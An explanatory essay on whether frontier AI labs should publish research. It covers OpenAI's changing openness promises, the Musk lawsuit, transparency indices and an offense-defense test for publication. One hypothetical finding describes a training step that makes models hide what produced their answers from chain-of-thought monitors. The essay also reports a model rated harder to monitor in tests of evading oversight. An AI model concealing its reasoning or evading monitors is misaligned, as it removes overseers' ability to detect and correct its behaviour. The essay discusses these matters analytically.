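# Should frontier AI labs publish their research openly as AI approaches human level?

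## What a lab decides when it publishes, and why human-level AI changes the question

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train some of the most capable AI models. They sell access to these models and research how to get stronger models out of the same computers, what each model can do, and how models go wrong. Labs that once published most of this research now keep much of it secret. Critics of the secrecy want outsiders to be able to check research that may affect everyone. Defenders answer that publishing a method also gives it to attackers and competitors, and that this matters more as AI gets closer to human ability.

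People on both sides often argue as if a lab either publishes or doesn't. In practice a lab chooses item by item.

### What there is to publish

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is, separately lists the architecture, parameters, training code, evaluation data, research paper and several other parts, most with their own suitable licence. Seger and colleagues worked out what each part lets another person do in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The table's rows on recipes, code, data and weights draw on their answers. The other rows matter when the subject is research as well as models.

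| What the lab releases | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The fact that a capability exists | Learn that the goal is reachable, then prepare for it or try to match it |
| Evaluation results | Compare models, check a lab's safety claims, see how fast the lab is moving |
| The idea behind a method | Try the idea, after working out the details alone |
| The full recipe (architecture, settings, training schedule) | Train a comparable model without paying for the search for good settings |
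| Code | Rebuild the architecture and repeat the training, given data and computing power |
| Training data | Examine the material, or train on it |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Run or modify the finished model very cheaply, given the architecture |
| Patents | Study the method, but use it only with the owner's permission while the patent lasts |

Publishing even a measurement alone can help a lab's competitors. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said it had decided to publish its progress on perplexity "despite its competitive sensitivity". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better, and OpenAI treats it as the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. A rival who sees the curve learns how fast OpenAI is progressing, but not which methods it is using. Labs also control when the public learns that a capability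 exists. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its announcement.

Most of the work is in turning an idea into a full recipe. A training run has many settings, such as the number of layers in the model, and engineers find good values by running trial after trial. Someone who has these values, and not only the idea, can skip the trials and get a better model for the same computing budget. Even a full recipe leaves out what Seger and colleagues call tacit knowledge, the things a lab's engineers know from practice and outsiders often need to train an advanced model. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method, whether a broad idea or a list of settings, that gives its owner better models for the same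 computing power.

A research paper and an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) raise different questions because a paper leaves the reader with more work to do. Someone who has the weights and architecture can run the model at once, train it further on new examples, and remove its safeguards. Users could remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of code. The reader of a paper still has to train the model. In 2023, the computing power to train a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million, so only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could do it. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model by releasing the code and giving the weights only to researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked a week later.

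Publishing a paper can have larger effects than releasing a model's weights. Weights give people one model with a fixed level of ability, which becomes outdated. A method can be applied to later models too, and whoever has the most computing power gains the most from it. Open weights therefore matter most to people who could never have trained the model themselves, while a published method matters most to rival labs and to states. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the irreversible spread of weights as a shared international concern, and a method that a few hundred engineers have read is no easier to recall.

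### Where human level begins

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed threshold. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kokotajlo sets the threshold at a system "at least as good as the best human" at every cognitive task, skill or job.

These definitions put the line in different places. Suppose a model does the work of most accountants, programmers and lawyers better and for less money, but the best few mathematicians and AI researchers still beat it. It arguably meets the Charter's definition but clearly fails Kokotajlo's. If a model instead matches the best human at every kind of thinking but can't control a robot, Kokotajlo would call it AGI. Under the Charter, the answer depends on how much of the world's valuable work is physical, since "economically valuable work" includes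 jobs like bricklaying. On most guesses about how AI will develop, models will reach the Charter's line first, perhaps by years, because "most" is a much weaker requirement than "all" and an ordinary worker is easier to beat than the best one.

Other definitions fall in between. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade AI by the share of skilled people it outperforms on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and call it "competent" AGI once it outperforms half of them, as Benjamin Todd relates in *Do we already have AGI?*. In *AGI*, a survey of definitions by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the term covers AI that can automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. The definition has had financial stakes, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on knowing when AGI had arrived, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed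 out.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 2026 briefing for the GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era" and told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar puzzle environments, gave Astra 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% on the standard set-up. They said a full score does not prove AGI, because closed puzzles leave out the open-endedness of the real world, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. Todd had judged that no model met the main definitions, but he wrote before Astra came out. OpenAI had given AGI less emphasis in its April 2026 principles, according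 to Euronews (2026).

A lab can decide whether to release a paper without settling any of this. Its decision depends on how much of AI research AI can do, and Todd expects that AI may be able to automate such research before it can do most other jobs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) distinguishes stages of this automation. An Automated Coder could replace a project's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher could also replace its human researchers, which takes what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated AI research is the work of such systems, and it can affect a lab well before any system meets Kokotajlo's definition, or even the Charter's.

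### What changes as AI gets close

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models two effects of a better training method. More people can afford a model of a given ability because training it takes less computing power (the access effect), and each developer gets a stronger model for the same budget (the performance effect). In this model, the richest developer reaches a new capability first, and one with a moderate budget reaches it after further gains in efficiency. Eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the richest developer has moved well ahead.

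Those effects were already present when models wrote mediocre essays, but they matter more now that frontier models are more capable. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity in its risk framework, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A method that makes such a model cheaper to train also makes that ability cheaper to acquire. The method is also worth more to its owner, since a stronger model can do more kinds of paid work and help invent the next method.

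That last possibility is the source of the worry about leads. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that two labs move at the same pace, one three months behind the other, and that capability on some scale doubles every six months. Three months is half a doubling, so the leader always stays about 1.4 times ahead. Now suppose AI does the research and each doubling takes only 70% as long as the one before. Six months in, the leader is still about 1.4 times ahead. At eighteen months it has gone through about six and a half doublings and the follower just under four, which makes the leader's model roughly six times as capable, although the follower is still exactly three months behind. A METR staff member wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if the curve is steep enough, a small initial lead can quickly become an overwhelming advantage. Publishing the method helps the follower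 make up some of those three months. Whether that is good depends partly on who is in front and what they would do with the lead.

The loop may not sustain itself, because new ideas get harder to find and a lab with unlimited coders still has a limited number of chips for experiments. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's simulation, the acceleration stalls until more computing power arrives. In others, superintelligence follows full automation of AI research within months. One of the project's forecasters put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three. Kokotajlo, who worked on the same model, trusts its estimate of when this final stretch begins more than its estimate of how fast it goes. These forecasts are careful guesses based on many inputs that are also guesses.

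There is firmer evidence that AI already takes part in the research. OpenAI told reporters that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company, and METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The value of a training method now depends on what AI can do with it, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

AI also changes who can use a paper. Tacit knowledge used to give published work some protection, because a reader could have the recipe and still lack the know-how to carry it out. An AI system that can read the paper, write the missing code, run it and fix the errors supplies some of that know-how. In 2023, Seger and colleagues noted that ChatGPT could write the code needed to run a downloaded model. *Agentic Publication Protocol* (2026) proposes publications that include the commands, scripts, data and software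 environment an AI agent needs to reproduce the main results and, if the researchers agree, instructions that pass on their wider know-how. The proposal aims to improve science, and it does not measure how many more people could act on a dangerous recipe. It seems clear enough that AI will let more people use published work, but the size of the effect is unknown.

This kind of assistant can fill in know-how, but it doesn't supply chips. Someone who wants to train a frontier model from a published recipe still needs the computing power, so a method that reduces that need adds to the help the assistant gives.

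### Three findings

Imagine that a frontier lab has three results ready to write up.

Finding A is a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability. The researchers train pairs of models at several sizes, one with the old method and one with the new, and find that the new model matches the old one with half the computing power. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, the strongest general-purpose model of June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million at the time, and that by September 2022 an equally strong model would have cost about $450,000. The cost therefore halved a little over three times in 27 months, or once every eight months, through better chips and better methods together. Finding A provides one such halving at once. The lab could announce the saving alone, describe the idea behind it, or release the settings and code that make it work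 at full size.

Finding B is evidence that a common training step makes models hide their reasoning. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other programs check it for signs of trouble. The lab trains two copies of a model that differ only in whether they go through the step, then gives both problems with a planted hint. Both use the hint equally often, but the copy that went through the step mentions it far less in its working, so a reader no longer sees what produced the answer. The lab uses this step in its own products and believes its competitors do too. The write-up could include the measurement, the name of the step, and enough detail for others to reproduce the effect.

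The background to finding B is real. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Outsiders spent days debating whether the company's training had caused it, Axios also reported. According to Planned Obsolescence, many companies have said they intend not to put too much training pressure on the chain of thought, and several have reported training on it by accident.

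Finding C is a weakness in the internet cryptography that keeps bank traffic private and lets a computer check that a software update comes from the software's maker. Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses of this kind in December 2026 without naming the algorithms. A model discovers finding C while the lab is testing the model's mathematics, and the lab's staff confirm that the attack works. The attack is mathematical and does not depend on how the model works, so a person who understands it can carry it out without the lab's model. The remedy is to replace the algorithm in every browser, server and device that relies on it, and the people who must do this are spread across thousands of organisations.

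## What the labs promised and what they publish now

Whether a lab breaks its word by withholding finding A depends on what it promised. OpenAI made the best-known promises and has publicly rewritten them several times, so its position is the easiest to follow.

### OpenAI's promises, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. The founders connected this openness to the lab's funding, reasoning that a lab with no investors to repay could concentrate on what was good for people. They hoped that when human-level AI came within reach, OpenAI would be a leading institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

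That promise is weaker than many of OpenAI's critics claim. A lab can encourage its researchers to publish and still hold back a particular result, and the founders set no rule for what would happen once AI got close to human level. OpenAI described its practice more flatly in an early mission text, written when it had 60 full-time staff: "We publish at top machine learning conferences."

The founders were discussing an end to this openness within a month. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then the research director, emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on a "hard takeoff", in which AI surpasses human ability too fast for anyone to react. A copy of the thread on GitHub includes his summary of the article's concern. If takeoff is hard and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming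 amount of hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that the lab should "start being less open" as it neared its goal. He wrote that the lab's name meant everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

The public learned of this exchange eight years later, when OpenAI (2024) released it to rebut a lawsuit from Musk. In the main text of its post, the company cut off Sutskever's sentence after the word "science". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes the parenthesis that followed, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* took this to mean that the lab's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic.

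That reading goes too far, since the paragraph just before it is an argument about safety. But the recruiting motive does explain much of what happened later. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that for about a decade, big technology companies had drawn academics away from universities with larger salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing. A new lab that wanted the same people had to match both offers. The freedom to publish was, in effect, a job benefit, and an employer can withdraw it once people will come for other reasons.

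In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI told the public roughly what Sutskever had told his colleagues. It said it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to this distinction between kinds of research. Under the Charter, OpenAI could keep the training method of finding A secret if it had a safety or security reason. It could also withhold the details of the cryptographic attack in finding C. Finding B, the evidence that a common training step makes models hide their reasoning, is the kind of work OpenAI said it would share more.

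### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the parameter counts for eight versions of the model and the mix of text used to train them. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power used, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

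In an interview with The Verge that week, Sutskever said competition was then a more pressing reason than safety for sharing less, though he expected safety to become as pressing as models grew more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share as much as it once did.

The Charter had said to expect less publishing, but only for safety and security reasons. Competition was a new reason, and an awkward one for an organisation whose founders had attributed its openness to its freedom from financial pressure. A defender of the company could cite the Charter's argument that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over how AI affects society. If that is true, OpenAI would lose that influence by giving away its lead, so protecting the lead is part of its mission.

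This answer would let a lab withhold every capabilities result, because any method worth publishing is worth something to a rival. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason led a lab to leave something out, because the omission looks the same either way. Some omissions do hint at the reason. Few attackers in 2023 could have used GPT-4's parameter count, since they could not have paid to train a model of that size, but Google could have.

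### The 2026 principles

By April 2026, OpenAI's stated principles no longer included a promise to publish research. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five commitments to guide the company's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter, so it's unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the Charter's sentence about publishing.

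Altman does promise some other kinds of openness. He says OpenAI will put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible and will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. He also says the company wants democratic processes, and not only AI labs, to settle the key decisions about AI, and that it deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". He now thinks OpenAI's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, was misplaced, but says it led to the useful habit of releasing systems step by step.

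This is close to what Sutskever meant by "open" in 2016. Everyone gets to use the product, but that doesn't serve the same purpose as publishing the research. Someone who uses a model every day learns what it can do, but not how the company trained it or what its staff found when they tested it, and it's hard to scrutinise the company's decisions without those facts. OpenAI still publishes some results that could help its rivals, such as its progress on perplexity. It does so by choice, and its current principles no longer include a line that a critic could cite in favour of releasing a particular paper.

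### What the Musk lawsuit settled

Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in August 2024. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. Under California law, money given for a specific charitable purpose must be used for that purpose, and Musk alleged that his co-founders had turned a charity into a for-profit, closed-source company. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claim before trial. She wrote that the evidence was unclear, but that Musk said he had attached two fundamental terms to his gifts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her description of them: "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit".

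Her order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), lists among the lab's founding tenets that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". The lab promised only to try, and the promise was about technology. The lawsuit was mostly about releasing models, not research papers.

The order also shows how commercial deals made OpenAI less open. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman shared plans for a new commercial venture with Microsoft. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded "an open effort to concentrate [machine learning] talent" so that OpenAI could build something closed and for-profit on top of it. Scott, an outsider, saw the same recruiting motive. The next year Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and received an exclusive licence to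 commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year. The deal barred OpenAI from making that model open source during the year.

At the trial, which began in late April 2026, the two sides disputed whether anyone had promised openness. Musk testified that Altman had reassured him, in conversation and in writing, that OpenAI "was committed to being open-sourced and a charity", Courthouse News reported. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors there was no record of a promise to open-source everything or to stay a nonprofit forever, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In closing, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

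The jurors never had to choose between these accounts. On 18 May they found that Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing, and they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI argued that the three years had begun by 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits.

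A complaint about openness alone might have had the same problem. The order quotes Musk saying publicly in September 2020, almost four years before he sued, that Microsoft's deal to license GPT-3 seemed "like the opposite of open".

The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Savitt called the outcome substantive, arguing that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Molo called it a technical defence and said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary that follows the case into August, explains why Musk had not yet filed notice of an appeal. The first phase did not end the whole lawsuit, so he had to ask the district court for a separate final judgment on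 it, which the court had not granted. Meanwhile the court had sent the whole dispute to mediation, and the claims still to be tried were mainly about antitrust and competition.

No court has decided whether OpenAI's founding statements bound it to anything. Even a win for Musk would have done little to help other people who want labs to publish, because he could bring the claim as a donor. According to the judge's order, the others who can enforce a charitable trust are the state attorney general, a trustee, or someone with a special interest in the trust. A scientist who joined the lab because it published, or a member of the public who believed the 2015 announcement, would have found it much harder to sue.

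### Counting the papers

In a July 2026 preprint, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis try to count the labs' papers. Ioannidis is a Stanford professor known for studying whether medical findings are reliable. He coined the term "stealth research" when he criticised Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that reached a $9 billion valuation without peer-reviewed evidence that its technology worked.

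The researchers took 317 AI companies valued at $1 billion or more and looked for papers from 1998 to 2025 with a company researcher as first or last author. The first author usually does most of the work and the last usually leads the group, so this method leaves out papers where company staff only helped. Herald Business reported the results. The researchers found no such papers from 166 of the companies, or 52.4%. The companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, about one in a thousand. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the group's papers over the whole period and received 92% of its citations, and OpenAI alone received 39.4%.

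Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers. Of the 1,988 company authors the team identified, 38% also held posts at universities or research institutions, where papers count towards a career. Some of the remaining publishing may therefore owe more to academic habit than to company policy.

The 52.4% figure is easy to misuse in arguments about frontier labs. Most companies worth a billion dollars don't train frontier models, and a firm that builds a scheduling assistant on someone else's model may have no research to withhold. The sample also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups and publish a great deal, so one paper in a thousand is not the AI industry's share of the science. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, which make up much of what frontier labs release. The researchers noted that they would also miss work that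 company staff published without naming their employer.

OpenAI's 39.4% is hard to interpret for a different reason. A 2018 paper has had eight years to collect citations and a 2025 paper about one, so a company that published influential work early and then stopped would keep a large share for years. The figure is evidence of how much OpenAI once contributed to the field, but it is compatible with the company contributing very little now.

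The researchers also found a correlation of 0.017 between a company's valuation and its number of papers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two rise together in a straight line. They concluded that investors almost entirely ignore a company's scientific record. That seems right, and if so, the market does not push companies towards publishing. Any push has to come from somewhere else, such as staff, customers or the law.

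The same number doesn't show that publishing is harmless to a company. Companies choose what to publish, and presumably they choose results whose release won't hurt them. Their valuations therefore don't show what would happen to a firm that published its best training recipe.

### Scores for transparency

Another measure of openness is how much a company discloses about its main model. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT assess this every year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on topics that include training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year,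 Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the measurement. In 2025 the team revised its criteria for the first time, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. It also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The other eleven companies averaged about 45, so those two scores account for about a quarter of the drop.

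The rest of the evidence still points to a decline. Meta released its Llama 4 model with no technical report. Google published the documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Changes in scoring can't explain either case. But the index measures openness about products more than openness about research. A company could score well by describing its data, energy use and customers, and still keep every new idea about training to itself.

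IBM showed that a high score is possible by getting 95, the highest in the index's history. It was the only company to give enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. The index team took the wide spread in scores as a sign that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, since all the companies face similar incentives.

### Labs that still publish their methods

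That conclusion is a little too quick, because companies in the same industry can have very different things to lose. Most labs that still publish their training methods either have no lead to protect or make their money from something other than selling access to the best model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, is the best-known case. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 gave the architecture, the number and type of chips, and the cost of the final training run, about $5.6 million excluding earlier experiments. A month later, in its paper on the reasoning model R1, it explained how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers, and described approaches that had failed, which rivals can now skip. It was still publishing ideas at the start of 2026, when it released a paper on letting a model look up stored patterns instead of recomputing them. Other Chinese labs have done similar things.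 In its 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot described how it kept a very large training run stable by changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons for publishing in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that a closed method gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He added that a lab gives up little by publishing, and that engineers take pride in having others build on their work. Sutskever made this last point in his parenthesis. A lab that needs to attract talent and has little lead to lose has good reason to publish, and OpenAI was such a lab in 2016.

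Companies that publish their methods don't always disclose much else. In the transparency index, companies that release their weights score better on average than those that don't, but DeepSeek and Alibaba release theirs and still rate as quite opaque. DeepSeek's papers explain how to train a similar model but include little about the data the company used or how it assessed the model's risks. For someone worried about rivals and attackers, that is close to the worst combination, because the papers help people build a model without helping them judge it.

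The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, goes much further. For its Olmo models, most recently the Olmo 3 family in November 2025, it releases the weights, the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model saved during training. The institute wants scientists to be able to study how a language model comes to behave as it does, which they can't do properly without the data. Because its models are well behind the frontier, the institute loses almost nothing by releasing them, whereas OpenAI would lose a good deal from a similar release. The releases probably teach the leading labs little they don't already know.

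### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta say

Anthropic, the only one of these three that started with a policy of holding back, explained it in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress in that area. It does publish safety research, and it said it would be careful even about demonstrating what its most capable models can do. This position is clearer than the one in the GPT-4 report from the same month, since it gives one reason and applies it to one kind of work. The reason also suits a company that sells access to its models, and a critic may fairly ask whether Anthropic would publish a training method if doing so were safe but would hurt its business.

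In 2017, Google published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. Google DeepMind has since tightened its internal vetting of papers. When the Financial Times reported the new rules in April 2025, the company answered that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its changes would preserve its teams' ability to publish. In that answer, it did not say which papers would still come out.

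Meta has moved furthest in the shortest time. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open-source AI, partly on public-spirited grounds and partly because Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away does not undercut its revenue. A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing new safety concerns. Both statements are mainly about models, and neither commits the company to publishing or withholding research. When he wrote the second, Llama 4 had been out for more than three months without a technical report.

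## Testing whether a result helps attackers more than defenders

In its Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but it gave no method for deciding which results raise them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer one in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which is to ask whether publishing a result with harmful uses will, on balance, increase or reduce the harm. The same paper can teach attackers a method and show defenders what to fix, so the answer depends on who gains more.

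The test covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the harm from rival labs moving faster and the ordinary benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public oversight. A result that fails the test may still be worth publishing for those benefits.

### What attackers gain

Publication gives nothing to an attacker who already has the knowledge or would soon get it, either by working it out alone or by learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor counterfactual possession.

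The third route is that another research group publishes the same thing next month. Scientists often use this possibility to justify publishing a risky paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe think they should leave it out of the decision. If every group reasons like this, every group publishes, and each can truthfully say that its own silence would have changed nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That was hard to expect of thousands of academics in 2020, but it is more practical for frontier labs, because only a few of them can produce some of these results and they can talk to each other.

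To use a paper, attackers must also notice it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires, such as equipment, money or practical skill. Some publications contain nearly everything an attacker needs and others only a small part. Defensive research can also help attackers, since knowing how a detector works gives them a better idea of how to get past it.

The people who gain most from a published result are skilled enough to use it but not to find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the lab releases. A deep insight helps strong groups that nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and model weights help people who can't afford to train the model. Capable AI probably moves the whole zone downwards, because it gives weaker readers some of the know-how they lacked and lets those at the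 top of the zone begin to find such results themselves.

For finding A, the training method that halves the computing power a model needs, the zone contains anyone whose budget is at least half, but less than all, of the old cost of training a dangerous model. These people couldn't train the model before, but with the new method they can.

### What defenders gain

Defenders might also have found the result themselves, and they need the skill to use it. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about the one it describes, and of little use when the danger is already obvious.

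How much publishing helps defenders also depends on how many people will start working on a fix once they know about the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change the code once and protect every visitor, but other fixes require millions of people to act separately.

Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also find many flaws on their own, so secrecy protects less. Security researchers therefore usually warn the software's maker, wait for a patch, and then publish.

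The same habit works badly elsewhere. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy he could offer was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. A centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter, although basic facts about the size of the explosion and the fallout do.

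Some biological results help attackers more, and others help defenders more. If researchers learn something about how to make a dangerous virus, the benefit to defenders depends largely on whether anyone can develop a treatment or vaccine in reasonable time. For some viruses nobody can, and HIV still has no vaccine. Where a treatment is feasible, publishing the result may speed up its development.

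Microsoft researchers discovered that AI tools for designing proteins could rework known toxins so that the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies missed many of them. They told the companies and biosecurity specialists and helped to improve the software before describing the problem in *Science* in October 2025, with a nonprofit controlling access to the detailed data and methods. This is a single case, and a favourable one, because the weakness was in software that could be patched. A finding about a pathogen itself would have no comparable fix.

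Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many AI results would be more like the locks than the software. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that. Detection might help, but attackers can train against a detector. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could study it. The team found that articles which got past their detector were harder for it to catch afterwards, unless it trained on many of them.

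Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. Their examples mostly involve machines imitating people, which was the main worry in 2019. Some of the most alarming abilities of current models involve finding software flaws, which patches can fix. Their conclusion is therefore weaker for those results, and it doesn't justify withholding AI research in general.

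Two years earlier, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had proposed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers assess the risk before publishing in technical areas of special concern. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive. They suggested that delaying or even withholding some AI results might be justified, and pointed to security researchers who give a software maker time to repair a flaw before disclosing it. They also warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires, for instance when the real motive is competition. They wanted anyone who withholds work to explain why publicly.

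Shevlane and Dafoe's factors make such an excuse easier to spot. A lab that cites misuse should be able to describe the attackers it has in mind, explain why they couldn't get the result anyway, and name the fix that defenders need time for. If it can't name a fix, it is proposing permanent secrecy and should say so.

### A break-even calculation

In this example with invented numbers, twenty capable attackers want to exploit a flaw. While the flaw is secret, each has a 1% chance of succeeding within a year, perhaps by stumbling on it. Once a paper describes it, each has a 3% chance. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 under secrecy and 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 after publication, if nobody fixes the flaw.

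Publication also lets defenders protect some of the targets. If they fix a share *f*, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.6 × (1 − *f*). This is below the 0.2 expected without publication only when *f* is greater than two thirds. If defenders fix half the targets, the expected number is 0.3 and publication does net harm. If they fix 90%, it is 0.06, and publication prevents more than two thirds of the successful attacks expected without it.

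If half of the attackers would have found the flaw anyway, ten have a 3% chance of success whether or not anyone publishes, and the other ten have a 1% chance under secrecy. Secrecy then gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 expected successes, so publication now helps once defenders fix more than a third of the targets. In general, if a share *g* of the attackers would find the flaw unaided, publication breaks even when defenders fix a share ⅔(1 − *g*) of the targets. When *g* is 1, secrecy protects nobody, so publication helps if defenders fix any targets.

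Other changes push the threshold up.

| Situation | Successes under secrecy | Successes after publication, nothing fixed | Share defenders must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic example | 0.2 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Half the attackers would find the flaw anyway | 0.4 | 0.6 | 33% |
| All of them would | 0.6 | 0.6 | Any |
| A private warning would get half the targets fixed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 83% |
| Publication also attracts 80 weaker attackers with a 1% chance each | 0.2 | 1.4 | 86% |

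People often forget the row on private warnings. A lab rarely has to choose between publishing a paper and staying silent, and if calling the right people would get half the targets fixed, publishing must do better than that. The row on weaker attackers illustrates the Goldilocks zone, since the eighty people who could not exploit the flaw while it was secret do more damage together than the original twenty.

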